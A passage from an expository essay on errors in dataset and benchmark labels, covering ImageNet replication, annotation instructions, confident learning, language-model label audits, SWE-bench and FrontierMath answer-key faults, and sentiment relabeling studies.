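The set with matched frequencies was meant to be the fair comparison, and on it models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Their order hardly changed. The best model on the old set came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, from 2012, was 64th on both. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the better models lost slightly less. If they had done better by adapting to the old photographs, they should have lost more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, probably because of small differences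 in how annotators had judged them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself had made the new set harder. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair ones will land heads every time. Matching the piles by number of heads pairs those fair coins with rigged ones, although their next ten flips will almost certainly include tails. Similarly, most Flickr candidates are worse matches for their class than the ImageNet photographs, which had already passed a selection, so a candidate that scores 0.75 with ten workers probably owes some of that score to chance.

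A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the original photographs follow one distribution, p₁, and those of the Flickr candidates follow a lower one, p_F. (Engstrom and colleagues use the beta distributions Beta(α+1, β) and Beta(α, β).) If n workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n+α+β) · p₁ + (α+β)/(n+α+β) · p_F

If α and β are both 2 and ten workers judge each picture, p₁ gets a weight of 10/14 and p_F a weight of 4/14. So 29% of the new set would look like unfiltered candidates. The error shrinks with more workers but never reaches zero.

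Engstrom's team then had 40 workers judge each photograph in the new set and in a sample of the old one. On average, 85.2% of workers accepted the label of an old photograph and 80.7% that of a new one, whereas Recht's workers had accepted the new ones slightly more often. When the team reweighted the new photographs to match the old ones on these better measurements, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise cut it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true frequencies cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, noisy matching explains about 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

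Old and new scores remained closely related after the correction, so models that did better on one set still did better on the other. However, each additional point on the old set now corresponded to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, down from 1.1. We can no longer conclude that better models lose fewer points on the new set.

The same problem arises when people build reference verdicts by keeping only the cases on which a few judges agreed. Suppose that 95% of judges would say yes to half of the cases and 70% would say yes to the other half, and that we keep only the cases where five judges all said yes. This removes most of the contested cases, those in the 70% group, but the five judges will happen to agree on some of them, and these will make up about 18% of the cases we keep. A new judge drawn from the same population and asked the same question will then disagree with about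 9.5% of the stored verdicts, even though judges' standards haven't changed.

Engstrom and colleagues also point out a bias that they couldn't correct. Standards may have shifted between the original annotation and the replication. The old photographs have passed both the original workers' standards and the newer ones, while the new photographs have passed only the newer ones. They would need to know more about both experiments to measure the effect.

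The gap between 71% and 85% on the old photographs shows that details of the protocol affect the result. The two teams used nearly the same code, interface and question, but Engstrom's team paid about twice as much per grid, put ten original photographs in each grid instead of three, shuffled the order of the pictures, and admitted only workers with at least 95% of their past tasks approved. The team considers this screening perhaps the most important change. In an earlier study they cite, 33.9% of unscreened workers failed an attention test, against 2.6% of screened workers, and 16.4% of unscreened workers reported having had a fatal heart attack. Because the team made all the changes together, we don't know how much each one contributed.

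### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

How annotators interpret the question matters more when they judge whether a post is hateful than when they label photographs, which have a subject that a specialist can identify. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which collects annotators' own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view written down in guidelines. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher studying what people find hateful, while prescriptive annotation suits a company that needs to enforce a content policy consistently.

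The team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another, given detailed guidelines, answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The control group answered the second question with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
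|---|---|---|
| Personal judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People in the control group agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. So the guidelines produced the agreement, and the stricter wording had little effect without them. An answer to "Does this post meet the criteria?" may record a personal opinion if the criteria were one sentence long.

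Raw agreement and kappa together also imply that the more common label (presumably "not hateful") made up about four in five answers in all three groups. An auditor who tracked only the share of posts labelled hateful could therefore have missed the change in instructions.

The high agreement doesn't show whether the guidelines were good or whether the three groups reached the same verdict on a given post. Guidelines also leave gaps, as Volkov and colleagues found when they had to keep revising theirs during the ReImageNet project. Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will fill such gaps with their own judgment. They mainly object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches, because the labels are then neither a proper survey of people's opinions nor the result of applying one rule.

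### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Annotators also have to decide what an item is about, and researchers can influence that decision by changing the context. One experiment, described with the sentiment studies below, showed annotators more posts by the same author. In natural language inference, the missing context is whether both sentences describe the same situation, as the example of the two sinking boats showed. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the makers of SNLI and MultiNLI assumed they do. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right only if both sentences describe the same situation.

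To find out how often this matters, the team examined 500 pairs from each corpus for which an earlier project, ChaosNLI, had collected 100 new labels per pair. The ChaosNLI annotators were not explicitly told to assume a shared situation. In about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs, Chen's team judged it unclear whether the sentences referred to the same things. The majority label was more often neutral in the unclear pairs.

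Chen and colleagues also conclude that unclear reference makes people disagree more, but their evidence is weak. They correlate the numbers of votes for two labels across pairs, and read a strongly negative correlation as agreement. But if hardly anyone chooses entailment, the votes for neutral and contradiction always add up to about 100, so the correlation is close to −1 even if people are evenly split on many pairs. Even on their reading, people agreed more about the unclear pairs in SNLI, where the correlation between contradiction and neutral is −0.61 for the unclear pairs and −0.23 for the clear ones.

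They have better evidence that models learn the assumption. They took factual claims, matched them with Wikipedia sentences that were mostly about something else, and labelled 1,143 pairs themselves. Only 66 were contradictions. A model trained on five inference datasets found nearly all of these, but just 16% of its contradiction predictions were right. This overstates the error rate in ordinary use, because the team picked pairs for which a similar model had already predicted entailment or contradiction. After the team removed training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction whose sentences shared few words, the share of contradiction predictions that were right rose only to 20%.

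### When a model answers first

Many annotators now correct a model's suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, tested how this affects disagreement between annotators. They asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and mark each as normal or abnormal (a criminal, accidental or catastrophic event). Each volunteer labelled five videos with suggested segments and five without. Each of the 30 videos had three annotators who saw suggestions and three who didn't.

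Annotators were faster with suggestions, averaging 146 seconds per video against 190 without. They also agreed slightly more, scoring 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without on a scale where 1 means identical segmentations and 0 means no more similarity than chance. This difference in agreement is small for a sample of 30 videos with three annotators in each condition. Even if the suggestions did reduce disagreement, most of it remained.

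Gutiérrez and colleagues argue that the suggestions removed noise without distorting anyone's judgment, because both groups matched the consensus equally well (0.64 and 0.63). But they built the consensus from all six annotators, so if suggestions had pulled three of them towards the model, the consensus would have moved too. A consensus of people who saw no suggestions would have been a better benchmark for both groups.

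Another of their results does suggest that annotators moved toward the model's segments. With suggestions, the segments scored higher on a measure of coherence in 25 of the 30 videos. But that measure relies on an image encoder from the same family as the one that produced the suggestions, so it may reward segments for resembling the model's. The team acknowledges this bias and warns that suggestions can anchor annotators. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the lost disagreement came from carelessness or honest differences of opinion. If human labels that began as a model's suggestions later serve as the reference for a related model, some of the agreement between them would come from the first model's influence on the labels.

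### If the question is lost

Suppose an auditor has a stored verdict that a post is hateful, and a newer overseer calls the same post acceptable. If nobody kept the original question and instructions, the auditor can't tell from the disagreement whether the overseer has drifted or whether the old annotator gave an opinion while the overseer applies a policy. The protocol's effect may not be small, since modest changes in recruitment, pay and page layout went with a 14-point change in how often people accepted the same class of photographs.

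Little can be learned about the missing question from the verdicts. High agreement between annotators suggests that they had detailed guidelines, but doesn't show what the guidelines required. Agreement can also come from a shared assumption, as it did when the five people who judged the race car were unanimous. Even if the guidelines survive, there is usually no record of the reason for a particular verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators don't normally record which guideline they applied to which item, and proposes that they should.

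An auditor who still has the items could ask new annotators about them using several plausible versions of the question. Items that get the same answer under every version are probably still usable, while those whose answers change with the wording aren't, unless someone finds the original instructions. This is an inference from the experiments, and it has limits. When Recht's team built ImageNetV2, they had the original instructions and still couldn't reproduce the original set.

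The ranking of overseers may be more stable than their level of agreement, as the ranking of models was on ImageNetV2. But those models had all learned from ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP 2, which had not, overtook EfficientNetV2 once the ReImageNet labels replaced the old labels. The ranking of overseers may also depend on which of them learned from the same source as the reference verdicts.

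## Checking only the labels that models dispute

Few teams have the resources to relabel a whole dataset, as the Prague group did with ImageNet's validation photographs. Many have people check only the labels that a model disputes. Error rates from such checks are easy to misread because nobody has checked the remaining labels.

### How confident learning picks its suspects

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced confident learning, a widely used method for choosing which items to check, in *Confident Learning* (2019). Northcutt and colleagues applied it to ten test sets in 2021.

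The first step is to get a model's probability for every class on every item. These predictions must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model hasn't learned from the item's own label, which it could otherwise repeat. The team usually trained a model on the training set, fine-tuned it on most of the test set, and took its predictions for the rest, repeating this until every part of the test set had been held back. For ImageNet, the team used an existing model that had learned from the training photographs.

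The second step sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that class across the items labelled with it. Models tend to give some classes higher probabilities than others, so a single threshold would be unfair to the classes that get lower ones.

The third step is to build a table of counts, with a row for each label in the dataset and a column for each class the model might predict. An item is counted in a class's column if the model's probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, only the most probable one counts. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat", the thresholds are 0.7 for cat and 0.6 for dog, and the model gives 0.2 to cat and 0.8 to dog. Only the dog probability reaches its threshold, so the photograph is counted as labelled cat but probably a dog. If the model had given 0.45 to cat and 0.55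 to dog, neither would reach its threshold and the photograph would be left out of the table, even though dog is the more probable class.

Here is what the table might look like for 100 photographs labelled cat and 100 labelled dog (the numbers are invented):

| | Probably a cat | Probably a dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Labelled dog | 4 | 76 | 20 |

The method scales each row up to its full 100 to allow for the uncounted photographs. That gives an estimated 10 dogs among the photographs labelled cat and 5 cats among those labelled dog, or 15 errors in 200 (7.5%).

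The fourth step turns this estimate into a list of suspects. The method ranks all the items by a margin:

margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

The photograph above has a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The 15 photographs with the lowest margins become the suspects.

Finally, people review the examples whose labels the model disputes. In the 2021 study, five crowd workers saw each one, along with clear examples of the given class and of the class the model preferred. Northcutt and colleagues counted the given label as an error if fewer than three of the five chose it.

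The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It allows for tigers being mislabelled as cheetahs more often than as CD players, but not for a distant tiger in long grass being mislabelled more often than one in a studio portrait. The model's probabilities can also be badly wrong for unusual pictures. Its predictions conflicted with the labels on a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, and the reviewers kept the original label both times.

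### Ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues had workers review every suspect label in eight of the datasets and a random sample of those in the two largest, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews.

| Dataset | Contents | Items | Suspects | Confirmed by reviewers | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
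| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
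| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of the suspects, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%. The reviewers rejected most of the suspects in the four datasets at the top of the table, so a team that replaced every disputed label with the model's choice would have damaged MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared confident learning's suspects in CIFAR-10 with a separate set of human labels for the same dataset, and also reported that the suspects corresponded poorly to the errors that people recognise.

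The review rule is biased towards finding errors, so "confirmed" is weak evidence that a label is wrong. A worker who clicked at random on one of the four answers (the given label, the model's label, both or neither) would choose the given label a quarter of the time. At least three out of five such workers would choose it only about 10% of the time, so a panel clicking at random would confirm about 90% of the suspected errors.

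Of the 725 labels that the team counted as errors in the IMDb sentiment dataset, 552 had no majority among workers for any answer. Most workers chose the opposite label for the other 173, or 0.7% of the dataset. In the Amazon sample of 1,000 suspect labels, 430 had no majority and 302 had a majority for the opposite label. The team had already removed two-star and four-star Amazon reviews as too ambiguous, and would presumably have counted more errors if it had kept them.

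ImageNet's 2,916 errors include 597 photographs on which most workers said that both the old label and the model's applied, so the old label was correct. On another 598, the workers reached no majority. A majority rejected the old label on the remaining 1,721 photographs, or 3.4% of the set.

### Do corrected labels reverse the rankings?

The study is best known for finding that correcting labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Northcutt and colleagues first scored 34 ImageNet models on the whole validation set with the errors removed, and their ranking hardly changed. They then looked only at the 1,428 photographs for which most workers had chosen the model's label over the old one.

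A model that matches the old label on one of these photographs repeats a mistake. NASNet-large, a big and accurate model, matched the old labels most often, on 19.6% of the photographs, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, least often, on 6.5%. Against the corrected labels, ResNet-18 ranked first with 82.4% accuracy and NASNet-large 29th with 66.3%. The team suggests that bigger models learn the systematic mistakes in ImageNet's labels, or that researchers have tuned newer models to score well on those labels.

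To see when this would affect a model's overall rank, the team randomly removed correctly labelled photographs, so that the corrected ones made up a growing share of the test. That share started at 2.9%, and when it reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a smaller model overtook a larger one after the share rose by about five points, but that result is based on only 18 corrected photographs.

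The ImageNet reversal is less general than it sounds. The study compared models from two software libraries, and under the corrected labels the two versions of ResNet-50 came 2nd and 28th, while the two versions of VGG-16 came 10th and 30th. Size can't explain these gaps, since both versions of each model share a design. SqueezeNet, a model designed to be tiny, came near the bottom.

The choice of photographs may also have favoured some models. A ResNet-50 picked which photographs to check and proposed their new labels, so the 1,428 photographs are ones for which a model of that kind had already predicted the corrected label. The set excludes photographs that NASNet-large would have labelled correctly but for which the ResNet repeated the old label. The 9% figure depends on the assumption that any other mislabelled photographs would resemble the ones in the set.

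ReImageNet offers a partial check, because it gave 8.3% of the photographs a different valid label, which is close to the crossing point. EVA-02 still scored highest on ReImageNet. Some pairs of models may have switched order, but weaker models did not generally overtake stronger ones.

### Language models that dispute the labels

Confident learning needs a model trained on the dataset's own labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) instead used large language models that had not been trained on the task. It covered four datasets from TRUE, a collection of source texts paired with generated texts, where each pair is labelled for whether the generated text is consistent with the source.

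The team ran four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral and Llama 3), each with four versions of the prompt, and averaged the probabilities they gave to "consistent" and "inconsistent". It then drew 160 items from each dataset. When the averaged answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing the label or the models' answer, and discussed any disagreements.

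| Dataset | Task | Models disputed the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarisation | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Across the four datasets, the researchers sided with the models on about 84 of 182 disputed items, or 46%. The models were right more often when they were more confident. When their confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the old labels were wrong.

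One of the BEGIN items has a source text about Hillary Clinton, the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the generated sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." The old label was "inconsistent". The models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the researchers agreed with the models. Other items were harder to judge. Before discussion, the two researchers agreed on 75.7% of the items they both judged, with a kappa of 0.49, and afterwards on 93.2%. Some of the labels they called wrong were therefore ones they had first disagreed about.

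Crowd workers would have been a poor substitute for experts. Nahum and colleagues had three workers with minimal qualifications label 400 of the items, and the workers agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.07). Northcutt and colleagues relied on crowd workers for most of their review, but those workers found nearly the same share of errors as experts did (42.2% and 41.4%) on the ImageNet photographs that both groups checked.

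The corrections changed the models' measured performance considerably. Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen consistent text a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Two of them, DeBERTa-v3 and the "NLI model" (a version of DeBERTa-v3 with extra training on inference data), are small models that the team fine-tuned on other items from the four datasets. The rest are language models used without this fine-tuning.

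| Model | Score, old labels | Score, new labels | Rank, old labels | Rank, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3 | 1 |
| NLI model | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 7 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2 | 8 |

Nahum and colleagues conclude that many supposed mistakes by language models were mistakes in the labels. This is true of the items they reviewed, but their procedure also favours the language models over the fine-tuned models. Every correction changed a label to the joint answer of four models, three of which are in the table. The team kept, without review, any label that the models agreed with, so mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators still count as correct answers. The fine-tuned models were trained on uncorrected labels, which puts them at a further disadvantage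 when they are tested on corrected ones.

The team also had the language models clean the training data, which avoids paying experts but means that no expert checks the changes. Reversing the labels that the models disputed most confidently improved the fine-tuned models by up to 4%. Reversing randomly chosen labels didn't help.

Models can look for missing labels as well as wrong ones. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, combined four vision-language models with confident learning and human checks on six image test sets, including CIFAR-100. One CIFAR-100 picture is labelled "forest" but also shows a man, and "man" is one of the classes. When the models were asked which labels from a list fit a picture, they often failed to answer "none" when none did. A model that recognised an oak tree might also add "apple". A suggestion from such a model is weak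 evidence that a label is missing, so people still need to look at the picture.

### Answer keys that can be checked

Recent audits have found mistakes in a large share of the answer keys for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as fixing a fault in a computer program or solving a mathematics problem. We might have expected these keys to be much more reliable than crowd workers' labels for whether a film review is positive, which may always be a matter of opinion.

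SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability with 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report for an open-source Python project. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed code passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

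*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports a review of the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code so that it reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that the description had left out. One set of tests covered three bugs in a mathematical function, although the description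 mentioned only one.

The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 struggled with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. The audit left out the 362 problems that o3 didn't struggle with. Some of those may have tests lenient enough to pass a fix that doesn't work. A model doesn't fail such problems, so a search that begins with failures can't find them.

Models can also pass faulty problems because they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. An audit based on GPT-5.2's failures would have missed that task. Nahum and colleagues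 similarly point out that a model that has memorised a dataset will tend to repeat its label errors instead of disputing them.

In the same post, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of those to be broken (27.4% of all the tasks), and five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

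This filter looked at more than failures, and it caught lenient tests. The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. But both percentages rest on the assumption that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. The engineers also weren't fully independent of the automated review, because they could consult its analysis after forming their own view and before settling on a label.

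A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's two figures, but it counts only tasks that a correct solution would fail, while OpenAI's also include tasks with lenient tests. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures come to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the commenter's range.

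Not every "broken" task can be impossible to pass, because the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 75%. Models may have passed some broken tasks by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements, or some of the tasks may have been sound.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and reviewed by expert mathematicians. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a second version on 12 June 2026, and says in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and 12 in the hardest, and removed 5 from the easier tiers and 7 from the hardest, which makes 147 of the original 350. The share of faulty problems was slightly lower in the hardest tier (38%) than in the others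 (43%). Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Scores rose after the correction while the order of the models stayed broadly similar, according to a repost of Epoch AI's announcement on the site Backlist.

Epoch AI once gave a random subsample of the FrontierMath problems a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it reported that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow.

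The jump from 5% to 42% most likely happened because the first reviewers missed many errors. Checking the answer to a problem that takes a specialist hours or days is hard, and reviewers who can see the author's solution can easily repeat its mistakes. Some of the corrections may also have been minor, and the second reviewers may have been stricter. The earlier sample was random, so the way Epoch AI chose the problems can't easily explain the jump.

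### The labels nobody disputes

When people review only disputed items, the overall error rate has two parts:

overall error rate = (share disputed × error rate among disputed items) + (share undisputed × error rate among undisputed items)

The review measures errors among the disputed labels and assumes there are none among the rest. Undisputed items usually make up most of a dataset, so even a low error rate among them can add substantially to the total. They also include mistakes that models have learned from the labels, such as calling kayaks canoes.

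Northcutt and colleagues measured the second part, which is unusual. They had experts check one suspect and one randomly chosen unsuspected photograph from each ImageNet class, though 66 classes had no suspect. At least two experts looked at each photograph, and they spent an average of 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for crowd workers. The experts agreed on 77% of the photographs and settled the rest together.

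| Experts' verdict | Suspects | Unsuspected photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Old label correct | 58.7% | 84.0% |
| The model's label is correct instead | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels are correct | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label is correct | 10.6% | 3.7% |

The experts found faulty labels on 41.4% of the photographs that confident learning had flagged and 16.0% of the others. Flagged labels were therefore 2.6 times as likely to be faulty, but 89% of the photographs were unflagged, and their faulty labels added 14 percentage points to the overall error rate. The team raised its estimate for ImageNet from about 6% to nearly 20%. Vasudevan and colleagues quoted the lower figure and Kisel and colleagues the higher one, which is why their accounts of the same study differ so much.

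In about half of the 20%, the old label is correct but another label is too. Counting only photographs whose old label the experts rejected gives an error rate of roughly 9%, fairly close to ReImageNet's 12%. About 3 points of that come from the suspects and 6 from the rest, so confident learning hadn't flagged about two-thirds of the wrong labels. These figures are rough because the experts checked the same number of photographs in each class, however many suspects it had.

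The undisputed photographs also serve as a comparison group. When a reviewer overturns a disputed label, we can't tell whether the model found a mistake or the reviewer would have rejected almost any label under the new rules. The experts faulted 16% of the undisputed labels, so only the excess over 16% among the disputed labels reflects the model's ability to find bad ones. For the comparison to work, the same reviewers need to see both kinds of photograph in mixed order, without knowing which are which.

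Having experts review even a small sample of the undisputed items would make Nahum and colleagues' results easier to interpret. The models disputed the labels of 182 of the 640 test items, and the other 458 kept their old labels without review. The models' combined answer matched the old labels on 71.6% of the items and the corrected ones on 84.7%. If experts reviewed 100 of the 458 and found 5 wrong labels, the estimated accuracy would fall to about 81%, because the models had given the same wrong answers. With a sample of only 100, the error rate among the undisputed items could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but that range is still more informative than assuming that the rate is zero. If the experts found no errors in the 100, we could be fairly confident that the rate was below 3%.

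A team can also review both disputed and undisputed items, with more from the disputed group. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt* at the language-learning company Duolingo, with labels for what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as gender or age. They sampled about twice as many items where a language model disputed the old label as items where it agreed. Their new labels for "male" and "female" matched the old ones almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese (below 0.1). Because the sample overrepresents disputed items, these values don't carry over to the full collection of about 195,000 texts. To estimate a rate for that collection, the team would have to weight each group by its real share. The new guidelines also changed what counts as evidence of a speaker's gender, so a low kappa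 doesn't mean that the old annotators were careless.

Checking a random sample removes the bias from choosing items by disagreement, but reviewers still can't find mistakes that they also make, as the early check of FrontierMath suggests. It also doesn't show whether a disputed label is an error or a defensible alternative, which is easier to judge when annotators give reasons for their answers.

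The same problem would presumably arise with reference verdicts. Suppose an overseer disagrees with 10% of the stored verdicts. An auditor reopens only those cases, and new judges side with the overseer in half of them. The overseer's agreement with the corrected verdicts rises from 90% to 95%, and reopening these cases could not have lowered it. If the overseer had learned the original judges' mistakes, it would agree with the mistaken verdicts, and nobody would reopen them. The auditor could also reopen a random sample of the cases where the overseer agreed, and any verdicts the new judges overturned there would count against the overseer.

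## New readers for old sentiment labels

Mistaken labels are especially hard to tell from defensible alternatives in sentiment datasets, whose labels record the feeling a text expresses. For example, the workers reached no majority on most of the IMDb labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors. Other teams have asked new readers about sentiment in ways that help separate wrong labels from texts that fit no single label.

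### Texts with more than one feeling

Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, objected to the practice of discarding tweets on which annotators disagree. The creators of the STS-Gold dataset discarded 26.5% of the tweets they had annotated, and most researchers who use the Obama–McCain debate tweets leave out 33.6%. The remaining tweets are easier to label, so people who relabel them will probably agree more than they would have on the full collection.

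The team collected 7,026 new tweets and had five crowd workers label each as positive, negative, objective or complicated. It told workers to prefer "complicated" when the sentiment was mixed, ambiguous or open to opposite readings. Because the tweets were new, the study didn't test any old label, but it shows what votes can produce a gold label.

| Votes for the most common answer | Tweets | Share |
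|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2,415 | 34.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 2,090 | 29.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 1,968 | 28.0% |
| 2 of 5 | 553 | 7.9% |

Workers rarely used the new label, "complicated". A majority chose it for only 62 tweets (0.9%), and all five workers chose it for one, by someone who found the iPhone 6s big and hard to use but still liked it. The 553 tweets without a majority label include one by someone missing their family's cooking, which two workers called positive, two negative and one objective. Most of these workers presumably thought their own answer was clear enough, so an auditor can't rely on a single judge to flag the verdicts that other judges would dispute.

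The team merged the 62 tweets with the 553 into a "complicated" class, which covers 8.75% of the collection. It argued that the tweets, not careless workers, caused the disagreement, because a simple classifier scored much worse on tweets with less agreement. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.80 on unanimous tweets, 0.68 on those with four matching votes and 0.53 on those with three.

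But careless workers could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are two labels, all tweets are equally clear, and each worker picks the right label 80% of the time. The majority will be wrong on 20% of the tweets that split three to two, but on only 1.5% of those that split four to one. A classifier would score worse on the first group because more of the gold labels in that group are wrong.

There is better evidence that the tweets themselves affect agreement. Objective tweets made up 78% of the unanimous group but only 50% of the group with three matching votes, so workers disagreed more about tweets that seemed to express a feeling. Carelessness alone also does not easily explain why annotators in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) usually agreed more with their own earlier labels than with each other's.

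### Labels that readers rejected

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal trained four classifiers on each of six published datasets, then reread the 1,113 test sentences, out of 7,162, that all four got wrong. They sorted these sentences into categories that could overlap, and found 277 incorrect labels, 214 sentences with no sentiment and 185 with mixed sentiment.

The incorrect labels were not spread evenly across the datasets. The counts below come from comparing the number of missed sentences in each dataset with the number left after the team removed the incorrect labels.

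| Dataset | Texts | Missed by all four classifiers | Label judged incorrect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | Tweets | 249 | 98 | 39% |
| Täckström | Product reviews | 129 | 34 | 26% |
| OpeNER | Hotel reviews | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Film reviews | 452 | 91 | 20% |
| Thelwall | Short online posts | 215 | 42 | 20% |
| MPQA | News | 39 | 6 | 15% |

Overall, the team rejected the labels on a quarter of the missed sentences. If the team was right, 277 of the test labels (3.9%) are wrong, and there may be more among the 6,049 sentences that nobody reread.

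A sentence without sentiment can still have a correct label, because "neutral" fits it well. Mixed sentences are harder to label. Of the 185 mixed sentences, 45% had the label "neutral", and most of the others had a positive or negative one. The team rejected the label for only 34 of them. For the other 151, the old label was a defensible description of one part of a sentence that said two things. Nearly a third of the mixed sentences contained a clause with "but", and splitting these in two might give each half a clear label.

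The selection distorts the count of mixed sentences in both directions. Such sentences are hard to classify, so they are probably overrepresented among the failures. But the team had already dropped news sentences that were both positive and negative, and sentences from the short posts that had no clear overall polarity.

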